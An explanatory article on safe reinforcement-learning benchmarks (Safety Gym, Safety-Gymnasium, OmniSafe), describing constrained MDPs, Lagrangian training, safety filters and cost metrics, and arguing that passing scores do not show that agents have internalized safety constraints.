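# What safe reinforcement-learning benchmarks measure, and whether they test internalized constraints

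## What is a safety constraint in reinforcement learning, and what would it mean to internalize one?

Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how to train agents to do a task well without causing harm along the way. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. Some trials go wrong, and a robot that learns near people or expensive machinery can do serious damage. Researchers have therefore developed training methods that limit what an agent does, and benchmarks, which are sets of simulated environments for comparing those methods. OpenAI's Safety Gym is one such benchmark, and Peking University's Safety-Gymnasium extends it.

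Both score an agent on its success at the task and on how much unsafe behaviour it shows. An agent with a good score may avoid danger by itself, or it may do so only while an outside mechanism restrains it and the dangers resemble those in training. Most of this section is about how to state that difference precisely.

### A robot, a goal and some hazards

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) introduced Safety Gym, whose tasks include moving a small robot across a flat floor to a goal circle. Several other circles are hazard zones that the robot should not enter. At every time step, sensors measure the robot's motion and the positions of nearby objects, and a neural network turns those readings into motor commands. This network is the robot's policy, the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. The robot earns reward for moving towards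 the goal and more for reaching it, after which the goal moves to a new place. The episode ends after 1,000 steps, and the total reward collected is the robot's return.

The robot can drive straight across a hazard zone, and sometimes that is the quickest way to the goal. Only a second signal, the cost, distinguishes a hazard from ordinary floor. The cost is 1 at any step when the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. The episodic cost is the sum of these costs over an episode, so a robot that spends 40 steps inside hazards and does nothing else unsafe has an episodic cost of 40.

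Safety Gym sends the cost to the training code in a side record, separate from the observation and the reward. The robot's sensors let the policy detect where a hazard is, but the policy does not receive the cost of entering one as an input. It can learn about that cost only if the training code uses it to adjust the policy's weights.

### The constrained problem

A designer could subtract a cost from the reward for each unsafe step, scaled by a fixed weight, but the right weight is hard to choose. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle while staying inside a safe region too small for the whole circle. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot pursued reward and incurred very high costs. With a weight of 5, it avoided the costs but never learned to earn any reward. Designers can't work out the right weight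 in advance from the safety requirement, which is one reason Ray and colleagues argue for stating the requirement as a limit.

The standard way to do so is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward. The constrained version adds one or more cost functions, each with a limit. Write R(π) for the expected return of a policy π, C(π) for its expected episodic cost, and d for the cost limit. The problem is then:

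maximize R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

Ray and colleagues set d at 25 in their experiments, which allows the robot to spend 2.5 per cent of a 1,000-step episode doing something unsafe. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) states the same problem with a separate limit for each cost function, and it discounts costs so that later ones count for less.

The constraint is weaker than the everyday meaning of the word because it limits only the expected cost, which is an average over episodes. A robot that avoids hazards in nine episodes out of ten and spends 250 steps in them in the tenth averages 25 steps per episode, so it meets a limit of 25. Some researchers use stricter constraints that cap the probability of a high-cost episode, the average cost of the worst episodes, or the expected cost in every state, but the benchmarks mostly use the plain average.

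C(π) also depends on more than the policy. The cost function defines what counts as unsafe, and the environment determines how many hazards there are and where they lie. A claim that a policy satisfies its constraint therefore applies only to one cost function and one distribution of environments, with whatever mechanisms were running at the time.

### Constraints imposed during training

The commonest way to solve a CMDP is the Lagrangian method, which replaces the fixed penalty with one that adjusts itself. Let θ stand for the weights of the policy network, f(θ) for its expected return, and g(θ) for the amount by which its expected cost exceeds the limit, that is, C − d. Training then works on the combined objective

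f(θ) − λg(θ)

where λ, the multiplier, is the current price of a unit of cost. The algorithm changes θ to raise this quantity and changes λ to lower it. In practice it updates the multiplier after each batch of experience:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(C − d))

Here α is a small step size. Suppose α is 0.01 and the limit is 25. If the robot averages a cost of 60 per episode, λ rises by 0.35 and the penalty for hazards increases at the next update. If the average falls to 15, λ drops by 0.1 and the robot can take slightly more risk. The multiplier never goes below zero, since a negative value would reward the robot for being unsafe.

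Adjusting the multiplier in this way guarantees little about the policies during training because, as Achiam and colleagues point out, only the policy at convergence satisfies the constraint. In their experiment with the four-legged robot, costs stayed near the limit until the robot learned to run, at around the 350th iteration, and then shot up faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting with a very high multiplier avoided such violations in their simpler environments, but it could greatly reduce return.

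Constrained policy optimization limits how far each update may move the policy, then looks within that range for the change that most improves return while keeping the predicted cost under the limit. It recalculates its multipliers from scratch at every update. The theory bounds how far an update can overshoot the cost limit, but the working algorithm only approximates that theory.

In both methods, the cost shapes the policy's weights during training and is not used afterward. The multiplier is part of the training algorithm, and it affects the finished agent only through the weights it helped to set.

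### Constraints imposed at run time

The alternative is to let the policy propose any action and have a safety filter, a component outside the policy, replace or block unsafe actions before they are carried out. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sort the methods that give hard guarantees by what they do to the action. All of these methods start from a check that takes a state and an action and returns 1 if it can verify that the action is safe, and 0 if it cannot.

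Action replacement swaps an unverified action for a safe one, such as a random safe action or a backup controller's command. If the robot heads for a hazard, for example, the filter might brake. Action projection instead finds the safe action closest to the one the policy proposed. It often uses a control barrier function, a function h of the robot's position that is positive where the robot is safe and zero at the boundary. For a single hazard, h can be the distance to its edge. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) uses a filter that requires h to shrink no faster than a rate α times h (this α is unrelated to the step size above). If α is 1 per second, a robot 2 metres from the edge may approach at up to 2 metres per second, a robot 0.5 metres away at up to 0.5 metres per second, and a robot at the edge may not approach at all. The filter removes only the excess speed towards the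 hazard and leaves sideways motion unchanged.

Action masking acts earlier in the loop and removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses. Suppose a robot has four possible moves, to which the policy gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first leads into a hazard. The mask sets the first probability to zero and rescales the others to 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17. This keeps the robot safe in this state, but the underlying network still gives the hazardous move a probability of 0.4. Because the robot never makes that move, it never learns from experience how bad it is.

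A shield is a filter derived from a formal specification. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes one version that gives the agent a list of safe actions, which amounts to a mask, and another that corrects the agent's choice afterwards. Its water tank example shows why a useful shield has to account for an action's later effects. The tank holds 100 litres, up to 2 litres flow in per second, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds once opened. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Engineers also use the term "run time assurance" for systems that monitor a controller and intervene in this way.

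Guarantees of this sort need a model of the system. Krasowski and colleagues note that the check is only as good as this model, which must cover everything relevant to safety, and that this class of methods cannot be used without such a model. Lagrangian training doesn't need one, because the agent learns about costs by incurring them.

A filter can also run during training, in which case the designer must decide what the policy should learn when the filter overrules an action it proposed. The training code can credit the proposed action with the reward that the corrected action earned, credit the corrected action instead, or penalize the proposal. Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledge that under the first option, the agent never has to learn to stop proposing unsafe actions. If a robot proposes to drive into a hazard and the filter steers it around, the proposal still earns the reward for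 the detour. A penalty discourages such proposals but does not guarantee that they disappear. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that in both cases the filter has to stay on after training.

### Removing the enforcement

From here on, "enforcement" refers to both run-time filters or masks and cost penalties during training. Removing a filter or mask means something different from removing a cost penalty.

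A filter or mask sits between the trained policy and the environment, so an experimenter can remove it. The experimenter can then run the same weights in the same environment with and without the filter, and the difference in unsafe behaviour measures how much of the safety came from the filter. Yang and colleagues made this comparison and found that a policy trained with only a filter did far worse without it. An agent that behaves safely or successfully only when its filter is active shows filter dependence.

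A penalty acts on a policy only during training. Once training ends and the weights are frozen, the multiplier and the cost signal no longer affect the policy, so every test of a frozen Lagrangian policy is already a test without enforcement. The policy does avoid hazards with nothing outside it to stop it, which is some evidence that it has internalized the constraint. But because enforcement is already absent, a test has to change something else to distinguish a robust penalty-trained agent from a fragile one.

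Many engineers intend to keep the filter in place. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) trains a task policy without telling it about the filter, deploys the two together, and proves that under its assumptions the pair can eventually perform as well as if training had taken the constraints into account. *FAITH* (2026) likewise puts no safety term in the task reward and leaves safety to a learned filter. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), the policy trains and deploys with the same filter and learns to avoid needless overrides. In designs like these, a policy that is unsafe alone is not a defect, because nobody intends to run it alone. The reason for wanting a policy that is safe without the filter is practical. Yang and colleagues work with humanoid robots, whose limited onboard computing power and noisy estimates of their own position make a run-time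 filter hard to rely on.

### A working definition

The literature uses "internalize" inconsistently. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) applies it to methods that build constraints into policy optimization, which describes the training but not how the trained policy behaves. Yang and colleagues apply it to the trained policy, which has internalized safety if it acts safely without a run-time filter. Their definition is easier to test, but by itself it would include any penalty-trained policy that stayed within its limit in its training environment.

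A more demanding definition is useful. An internalized constraint is one that the policy itself keeps to, so that adherence survives three changes:

- Enforcement goes. The experimenter switches off the filter or mask, or the penalty ends with training.
- The costs change. The designer reprices unsafe behaviour, moves the limit, or stops charging for hazards while the agent goes on learning.
- The hazards shift. They become more numerous, larger or faster, or turn up in arrangements that training did not cover.

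The second change, to the cost assigned to hazards, cannot alter what a frozen policy does, because the policy does not observe the cost. It alters only the score. Changing the costs tests something when the agent continues to train, or when its designer has made the cost limit one of its inputs. Even then, if the safety requirement itself has changed, a good agent should adapt, and an agent that keeps following the old constraint has internalized the wrong thing. The clearest test keeps the requirement fixed and removes the incentive to respect it.

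The third change, a distribution shift, means that the robot faces layouts drawn from a different distribution than the one it trained on, for example when a robot that trained among a few hazards has to cross a floor crowded with them. A new layout alone doesn't qualify, because Safety Gym randomizes the layout in every episode, so the robot already meets unfamiliar layouts from the same distribution during training.

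This is a working definition, and adherence under it is a matter of degree. A robot whose episodic cost rises from 20 to 30 when its filter is removed has kept most of its safe behavior, while one whose cost rises to 300 has kept very little. A policy can keep to its constraint under one change and violate it under another, so a single verdict of "internalized" would usually hide these differences. An evaluation also has to consider return, because a robot that stays parked on a safe patch of floor satisfies its constraint under almost any change but is useless.

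The definition covers only behaviour, not what the network represents. One robot might steer away from anything its sensors register as a hazard. Another might have learned to stay close to the walls, in a training environment where the hazards happened to be near the middle of the floor. Their costs in that environment could be identical, and would differ only when someone put a hazard by the wall.

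## What do Safety Gym, Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe test and report?

The baseline experiments in Safety Gym, Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe compared training algorithms by scoring each agent in the kind of environment it had trained in. They did not put hazards in new kinds of places after training. The two later projects kept many of Safety Gym's tasks and its usual cost limit, so its protocol explains much of theirs.

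### Robots, tasks and things to avoid

OpenAI released Safety Gym in November 2019 to measure progress towards agents that respect safety constraints while they train. OpenAI's announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), describes cases like a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience any.

The software consists of a tool for building environments and a ready-made suite for comparing algorithms. The suite has 27 environments, which combine three robots, three tasks and three levels of difficulty.

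The simplest robot, Point, moves on a flat plane with one control for turning and one for driving. Car has two wheels with separate motors, which it must coordinate even to go straight. Doggo is a four-legged robot with three joint controls per leg, and it has to learn to walk before it can do any of the tasks. The tasks are Goal, in which the robot moves to a series of target circles; Button, in which it presses whichever of several buttons lights up; and Push, in which it pushes a box into a target circle.

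Safety Gym has five kinds of unsafe element:

- Hazards are the circular zones on the floor.
- Vases are small, fragile blocks that the robot should not touch or move.
- Pillars are rigid obstacles fixed in place.
- Buttons become unsafe in the Button task when they are not the one that is lit.
- Gremlins are moving objects, and the robot has to stay out of their way.

The nine level 0 environments contain no unsafe elements, and researchers use them to check that an algorithm can learn the task at all. The other 18 environments have constraints, with some unsafe elements at level 1 and a high density of them at level 2.

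In Goal and Push, an agent trained at level 1 and tested at level 2, or the reverse, faces a different cost function as well as a different layout. Level 1 of Goal has a single vase that the robot can hit at no cost, while level 2 has more hazards and adds a cost for vases. Push treats pillars the same way. Only Button assigns costs to the same things at both levels, which differ in the number of hazards and gremlins.

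Safety Gym returns a separate cost for each kind of element, plus a total. In the ready-made suite, the total is binary, so a robot that hits a vase while in a hazard incurs a cost of 1 for that step, not 2. Safety Gym sets no cost limit because Ray and colleagues think the system's designer should choose it.

### How Safety Gym scores an agent

Ray and colleagues track three metrics throughout training. Average return and average episodic cost describe the current policy. The third metric, the cost rate, is the sum of all costs since training began divided by the number of steps taken, so it reflects the agent's unsafe behaviour over the whole of training.

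With a cost limit of 25, a cost rate of 0.025 means that the average training episode just met the limit. Point and Car trained for 10 million steps, so at that rate they could act unsafely in 250,000 of them. Doggo trained for 100 million steps.

The developers considered their choice of cost rate debatable. They could have counted only costs above the limit, but they reasoned that equal amounts of cost usually carry equal risk, whether above or below it. Dividing by the number of steps also lets them compare runs of different lengths. They concede that a run whose costs vary widely can have the same cost rate as a steady one.

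Safety Gym's ranking places every agent that meets the cost limit above every agent that exceeds it, whatever their returns. Suppose one robot averages a return of 20 and an episodic cost of 26, while another stays parked and scores zero on both. With a limit of 25, the parked robot ranks higher. If two agents both meet the limit after equal amounts of training, one ranks higher if it has a better return or a lower cost rate over the whole of training and is no worse on the other measure. Their final episodic costs aren't compared at this stage, so a policy that ends training at a cost of 24 ranks no lower than one that ends at 2 unless their returns or cost rates also differ.

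Returns and costs vary a great deal between environments, so Ray and colleagues rescale them before averaging. Their yardstick is proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that they trained on reward alone. Write R, C and ρ for an agent's return, episodic cost and cost rate, d for the cost limit, and add the subscript PPO for the values that PPO reached in the same environment. The normalized scores are then:

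- return: R / R_PPO
- violation: max(0, C − d) / (C_PPO − d)
- cost rate: ρ / ρ_PPO

The second denominator has a small minimum value to prevent division by zero. With a cost limit of 25, if PPO ends with an episodic cost of 85 and another agent ends with 40, the other agent's violation is 15/60, or 0.25. Every agent within the limit has a violation of zero.

### The baseline results

Ray and colleagues trained five algorithms on all 18 constrained environments, with three random seeds for each. Besides PPO, they used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which also ignores costs and which limits how far each update can move the policy. They added a Lagrangian version of each, and constrained policy optimization (CPO), the method that recalculates its penalty at every update. These are the averages at the end of training:

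| Algorithm | Normalized return | Normalized violation | Normalized cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The Lagrangian methods removed about 97 or 98 per cent of PPO's excess cost, but they also lost two-thirds or more of its return. The loss of return was greater in more crowded environments. TRPO-Lagrangian kept about half of PPO's return at level 1 but only 15 per cent at the more crowded level 2.

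A good safety score can mean little if the robot earns almost no return, as the results for the Doggo robot show. PPO taught Doggo to walk and earn high returns. TRPO-Lagrangian reached 5 per cent of those returns and PPO-Lagrangian reached none, both with violations of about 0.02. Those safety scores look excellent, but the robots had hardly learned the task. Ray and colleagues conclude that the constrained algorithms they tried struggle to learn safe walking.

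CPO did worse in Safety Gym than Ray and colleagues expected. In 2017, Achiam and colleagues had found that CPO kept to its constraints better than a Lagrangian method did, and Joshua Achiam was also an author of the Safety Gym paper. In Safety Gym, CPO earned more than twice the return of TRPO-Lagrangian, but its excess cost was 59 per cent of PPO's, so it falls below both Lagrangian methods under the ranking rule. OpenAI described this as overturning a previous result in the field. Ray and colleagues attribute the result to errors in CPO's approximations, and infer that their environments are harder than the earlier ones. They also left out a component of the 2017 version, a learned predictor of failures that reshaped the cost signal, which may have contributed.

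Later work shows that how far CPO exceeds the cost limit depends a good deal on the implementation. Safety-Gymnasium compares OpenAI's version, published in Safety Starter Agents, with its own on four navigation tasks. OpenAI's version ended at 2.0 to 3.7 times the cost limit and Safety-Gymnasium's at 1.1 to 1.8 times. Both exceeded the limit on all four tasks, so the problem isn't limited to OpenAI's code. Safety-Gymnasium's version also earned less return, though the difference was small on the Goal task with Point.

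### New layouts, but no test set

Ray and colleagues redrew the layout in every episode because they worried that agents could succeed in older benchmarks, such as Atari games, with little or no generalization. They considered this a particular problem for safety. An agent that has memorized one route past the hazards has learned very little about hazards. Point and Car each train on about 10,000 random layouts, so memorizing routes doesn't help.

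Within each environment, all of those arrangements come from one distribution. Unlike the developers of CoinRun, a benchmark of randomly generated game levels, Ray and colleagues say they did not split their layouts into training and test sets. They also say that their tool makes such a split easy and that the suite offers many natural ways to choose one.

The robot already encounters unfamiliar layouts in training, so a test set drawn from the same distribution would produce much the same results. The protocol has no test set drawn from a different distribution, with denser hazards or hazards in places where the training layouts never put them.

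The timing of the measurements has a similar effect. Ray and colleagues want safety scores to cover all of an agent's actual experience, rather than separate test runs. This suits the problem they set out to study, because a separate test would miss any injuries a robot caused while learning. Their protocol therefore has no test phase, and even the final scores come from the end of the training run.

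However, a Lagrangian agent's final score measures a policy that the penalty is still correcting, so it is a poor test of whether the agent has internalized the constraint. To find out how the policy behaves without further correction, a researcher would have to freeze the weights and run more episodes.

Ray and colleagues recommended two experiments under changed conditions. In the first, an agent moves to an environment with the same task but different safety requirements, and the experimenter observes how quickly it adapts. They suggest using levels 1 and 2 of the same task. In the second, the requirements stay the same but the task changes, and the agent may lose its safe habits while it learns the new task. They ran neither experiment, and OpenAI listed transfer and distribution shift among the open problems when it released the suite.

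Neither proposal, as it stands, would test internalization, because the agent keeps learning instead of being evaluated with a frozen policy, and the cost penalty stays on. Moving from level 1 to level 2 in Goal and Push also changes which objects incur a cost. If a robot's cost jumped in Goal, the cause could be the extra hazards or the vases, which it could previously hit without penalty. The Button task would give a cleaner comparison.

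### Safety-Gymnasium and SafePO

Safety Gym depended on mujoco-py to connect its Python code to the physics simulator, and support for mujoco-py ended after 2021. Ji and colleagues rebuilt the suite without mujoco-py as Safety-Gymnasium and extended it considerably. They added two robots to the original three: a racing car with realistic steering and a four-legged "ant".

Safety-Gymnasium also adds tasks. In Circle, the robot earns reward for running around a circle but incurs a cost when it crosses boundaries that cut off part of the circle. In the velocity tasks, simulated animals and humanoids earn reward for running fast and incur a cost of 1 at every step above a speed limit. In other environments, the agent sees only camera images, or several agents each control part of one body. In another set, two robotic hands pass a ball while keeping the joints of one finger within a restricted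 range.

Ji and colleagues criticize Safety Gym's binary costs for discarding information. A robot that sends a vase flying incurs the same cost as one that nudges it, and a robot that breaks two rules at once incurs the same cost as one that breaks a single rule. Costs that vary in size give a training algorithm more information, but a limit of 25 then no longer corresponds directly to 25 unsafe steps.

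Safety-Gymnasium comes with Safe Policy Optimization (SafePO), a companion library of 16 algorithms. Ji and colleagues evaluated these algorithms across 54 environments, made up of 40 navigation tasks, six single-agent velocity tasks and eight multi-agent velocity tasks. The navigation tasks cover all five robots on Goal, Button, Push and Circle at levels 1 and 2. The camera and robotic-hand environments are not part of the 54.

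The scores come from ten evaluation iterations with several random seeds, all at a cost limit of 25. Ji and colleagues divide return by PPO's return, as in Safety Gym, but they divide cost by the limit. A normalized cost of 0.8 therefore means a cost of 20 per episode, and anything above 1 is a violation. The normalized cost shows how far below the limit an agent stayed, whereas Safety Gym's violation score is zero for every agent within the limit. For each task, they highlight the highest-return algorithm that stays within the limit, which is similar to Safety Gym's ranking rule.

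The Goal task at level 1 with the Point robot shows how the scoring works:

| Algorithm | Return | Episodic cost | Normalized return | Normalized cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 26.32 | 48.20 | 1.00 | 1.93 |
| CPO | 20.52 | 27.44 | 0.78 | 1.10 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 18.99 | 22.87 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 12.46 | 37.62 | 0.47 | 1.50 |

TRPO-Lagrangian comes out best. CPO earned more, but it missed the limit by about two and a half units of cost per episode.

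Results differed sharply between types of task. On the velocity tasks, PPO-Lagrangian's cost was 98 per cent lower than PPO's, and its return was 45 per cent lower. Ji and colleagues write that all the constrained algorithms kept their average costs within the limit on these tasks. That is true of averages across the six single-agent tasks, but TRPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit on the humanoid task, with an average cost of 59.85.

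Navigation was harder. In their normalized results for the 20 navigation tasks at level 1, PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit on six tasks, while TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO each exceeded it on 12. These figures give less reason for confidence than Ray and colleagues' finding that Lagrangian methods enforced constraints more or less reliably. An agent that exceeds its limit in its training environment has failed to meet the constraint even before anyone removes enforcement or moves a hazard.

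The constrained algorithms again did poorly with the Doggo robot. On the level 2 Goal task, PPO got a return of 42.04, while none of the eight constrained algorithms got more than 0.28, though all eight stayed well under the cost limit.

The evaluation iterations bring Safety-Gymnasium a little closer to a test of a finished policy than Safety Gym was, but they still test the policy on the task it trained on. The results no longer include the cost rate. An example in SafePO's *Logger* documentation records return and cost for an episode, and the paper's comparison tables report the same two quantities. In place of the cost rate, Ji and colleagues chart the share of training each algorithm spent in bands ranging from "strongly unsafe" to "strongly safe". PPO-Lagrangian landed in the extreme bands more often than CPO because its costs swung further to either side of the limit. The chart shows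 how unstable training was, but not the total amount of unsafe behaviour.

### OmniSafe

Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium supply environments for testing agents. OmniSafe, from the same Peking University group as Safety-Gymnasium, supplies algorithms that researchers run on environments such as the Safety-Gymnasium tasks. It has no hazards or layouts of its own.

Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2023) introduced the OmniSafe library in *OmniSafe*. They pointed out that OpenAI had not maintained Safety Starter Agents since its release and that it contained only four algorithms. OmniSafe has dozens, including algorithms that learn from the current policy's latest experience, algorithms that reuse older experience, algorithms that build a predictive model of the environment, and "offline" algorithms that learn from a fixed set of recorded data.

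The published results cover six velocity tasks and eight navigation tasks that use Point and Car. For each algorithm, the developers report the mean and standard deviation of return and cost over ten evaluation iterations with several seeds. They also plot return and cost during training, with a cost limit of 25. On the Goal task at level 1 with Point, TRPO-Lagrangian's cost was 22.98, almost identical to SafePO's figure, and CPO again finished slightly over the limit, at 28.84. PPO-Lagrangian's cost averaged 25.80, compared with 37.62 in SafePO, but the standard deviation of 34.99 makes the two results hard to tell apart.

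Some OmniSafe algorithms use a modified problem in which the episode stops once the agent's costs exceed a set amount. Ji and colleagues explain in a note that this is why some of those algorithms have a cost of exactly 25.00. The cut-off enforces a limit from outside the policy, and it was still active when the developers measured the cost, so these scores need separate treatment. They don't show that a policy has learned to stop just short of the limit, and the same policy might incur far more cost without the cut-off.

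According to its *Base On-policy Algorithms* documentation, OmniSafe logs the average episodic cost and average return for each round of training. Its logger can also record the minimum and maximum. In the example in the logger's documentation, costs range from 22.38 to 25.48, with a mean of 23.93. Offline algorithms don't need an environment to learn from, so OmniSafe creates one only to evaluate the agent.

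OmniSafe and SafePO can both save trained models, so researchers could test a saved policy under changed conditions by loading it into a more crowded environment, freezing its weights and counting its costs. The policy's inputs would have to match those it had in training. In environments derived from Safety Gym, each lidar sensor detects only one kind of object, so a robot that trained without a pillar sensor would have no input for detecting pillars. The main text of the OmniSafe paper sets out no procedure for testing a trained agent in a different environment, and its comparisons test each agent on its training task.

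The table below compares what the developers of each project reported.

| Project | During training | After training | Under changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym | Average return, average episodic cost and cost rate | Normalized scores from the end of the training run, with no separate test phase | No results; Ray and colleagues recommend two transfer experiments, and the environment builder can support them |
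| Safety-Gymnasium with SafePO | Return and episodic cost, and the share of training in each safety band; no cost rate | Return and cost from ten evaluation iterations on the training task | No results; researchers could test saved models at another level or in a custom environment |
| OmniSafe | Average return and episodic cost for each round, with optional minimum and maximum | Mean and standard deviation of return and cost from ten evaluation iterations on the training task | No results in the published comparisons; researchers would have to supply the changed environment |

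## What can the reported cost numbers show, and what do they hide?

In Safety Gym's 1,000-step episodes, a cost rate of 0.025 corresponds to the usual cost limit of 25 per episode. Ray and colleagues list this simple link to the limit as one advantage of the measure, but very different training runs can have the same cost rate.

### Three runs with one cost rate

Imagine three robots that each train for 1,000 episodes, or a million steps:

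- The steady robot incurs a cost of 25 in every episode.
- The alternating robot incurs 0 in one episode and 50 in the next, throughout training.
- The improving robot incurs 205 in each of its first 100 episodes and 5 in each of the remaining 900.

Each robot's costs add up to 25,000, so all three have a cost rate of 0.025. But by the end of training, the improving robot has learned to stay out of hazards almost entirely, while the steady robot spends as long in them as it did at the start. The average episodic cost at the end of training shows this difference, since it is 5 for the improving robot and 25 for the steady one. The alternating robot also averages 25 over many episodes, so this measure doesn't distinguish it from the steady robot.

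Ray and colleagues defend the cost rate by arguing that it corresponds directly to safety outcomes, since a lower rate means that fewer unsafe things happened. If the robots had trained in a real building, each would have done 25,000 unsafe things, whatever the order, so treating the three runs as equal is reasonable for someone who cares about damage during training. Ray and colleagues would still prefer the steady robot to the alternating one, because they consider unstable runs "clearly less desirable". They also warn that a much longer run can "average away" its early failures. If the improving robot trained for another 9,000 episodes at a cost of 5, its cost rate would fall from 0.025 to 0.007, even though its first 100 episodes would be as bad as before.

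Two measures in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) would distinguish the runs. The violation rate is the share of training episodes whose cost exceeds the limit, and the violation magnitude is the average excess cost in those episodes.

| Robot | Cost rate | Violation rate | Violation magnitude | Cost at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.025 | 0% | none | 25 |
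| Alternating | 0.025 | 50% | 25 | 0 or 50 |
| Improving | 0.025 | 10% | 180 | 5 |

The steady robot has a violation rate of zero, yet it ends up spending five times as long in hazards as the improving robot. Both measures depend on the limit, and a cost of exactly 25 does not count as a violation.

### Long violations and short ones

None of these measures captures how unsafe steps are distributed within an episode. A robot that clips 40 hazards for one step each has the same episodic cost, 40, as a robot that sits in one hazard for 40 steps. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, argue that the long stay does more harm and teaches the agent less about where the boundary lies. They propose measuring expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC).

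For each episode, the experimenter divides the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps by the length of the episode. In a 1,000-step episode, this score is 0.001 for the robot that clips edges and 0.04 for the one that sits still. Training algorithms collect episodes in batches, called rollouts, and a rollout's score is the highest among its episodes. Eckel and colleagues then divide training into thirds, keep the worst 10 per cent of rollout scores in each third, and average them.

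They trained five algorithms with three random seeds each. One task was SafetyPointCircle1, Safety-Gymnasium's Circle task at level 1 with the Point robot. The algorithms were CPO, TRPO-Lagrangian, and three constrained versions of soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses old experience. SAC-Lagrangian has an adjustable penalty, SAC-LB replaces that penalty with a smooth barrier function, and WCSAC constrains the average cost of the worst outcomes. The cost limit was 25.

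| Algorithm | Cost rate | EMCC, first third | EMCC, middle third | EMCC, last third | Episodic cost after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 13.23 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 74.73 |
| WCSAC | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 92.67 |
| SAC-LB | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 119.53 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 182.40 |

SAC-Lagrangian has the highest cost rate, about twice that of TRPO-Lagrangian, but the lowest EMCC in the last two thirds of training. Its robot broke the rules often, but only briefly each time. Eckel and colleagues infer that TRPO-Lagrangian explored more dangerously. A reader would not have guessed this from the cost rate or the cost curve.

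That reading needs some caution. The finished SAC-Lagrangian agent averaged more than seven times the cost limit, so its brief violations added up to a lot of unsafe behaviour. The comparison is also uneven because TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO collected 20 episodes per rollout on this task, while the SAC algorithms collected one. The worst tenth of one-episode rollouts is the worst tenth of episodes, but each rollout in the worst tenth of 20-episode rollouts contributes only one episode, or one in 200 overall. TRPO-Lagrangian's EMCC therefore comes from a more extreme part of its record than SAC-Lagrangian's, and the calculation doesn't correct for this.

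A comparison in Circle2D, a small environment built by Eckel and colleagues, holds despite this objection. The agent earns reward for approaching the centre of a circular region that it must not enter, in episodes of at most 50 steps. On the hardest level, CPO and WCSAC had the same cost rate, 0.11, but in the last third of training CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50. CPO's EMCC was lower even though CPO had ten episodes per rollout to WCSAC's one, which should have raised its EMCC.

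WCSAC had the longer violations during training, but it produced the safer agent. Its trained policy averaged a cost of 0.01, while CPO's averaged 8.28, above the limit of 5.

Even a policy that ignores the constraint can have a low EMCC. On the same level, TRPO-Lagrangian learned to drive straight through the forbidden region, at a cost of 9 per episode. Its EMCC in the last third was 0.19, lower than any other algorithm's and close to the 0.18 that nine consecutive steps out of 50 would give. Eckel and colleagues recognize this pattern and recommend reading EMCC alongside the cost curve.

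EMCC helps when episodes can end early. On the task with a one-legged hopper and a speed limit, TRPO-Lagrangian had lower episodic costs than SAC-LB early in training, but its episodes were also much shorter, which left the hopper less time to break the limit. EMCC removes that advantage by dividing by episode length. In the first third of training, TRPO-Lagrangian's EMCC was higher than SAC-LB's, at 0.85 compared with 0.76.

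### What a limit of 25 permits

Training metrics measure how much harm a robot did while it learned. Whether the finished policy has learned to avoid hazards is a separate question, and the cost limit is the main difficulty in answering it.

A policy that enters hazards for 25 steps in every episode meets a limit of 25, so it counts as safe on the benchmarks. It may also be the best possible policy under that limit. Suppose that each shortcut puts the robot in a hazard for five steps and adds 0.5 to the return by getting it to its goal sooner. Under a limit of 25, the robot gets the highest return by taking five shortcuts per episode. A robot that takes none gets 2.5 less return, and the constrained problem has no reward for staying further below the limit.

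The Lagrangian method pushes training the same way. Whenever the robot's cost is below the limit, the multiplier falls and hazards are penalized less, until the robot incurs more cost or the multiplier reaches zero. If training converges on an optimum with the multiplier still above zero, the expected cost equals the limit. Safety-Gymnasium's comparison highlights the highest return among the algorithms within the limit, so it would also favour the robot that takes five shortcuts over the one that takes none.

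A passing score therefore shows only that the robot runs into hazards no more often, on average, than the benchmark allows. A policy that merely keeps its contact with hazards within that limit passes as easily as one that avoids them, so the score is not evidence that the robot has learned a prohibition.

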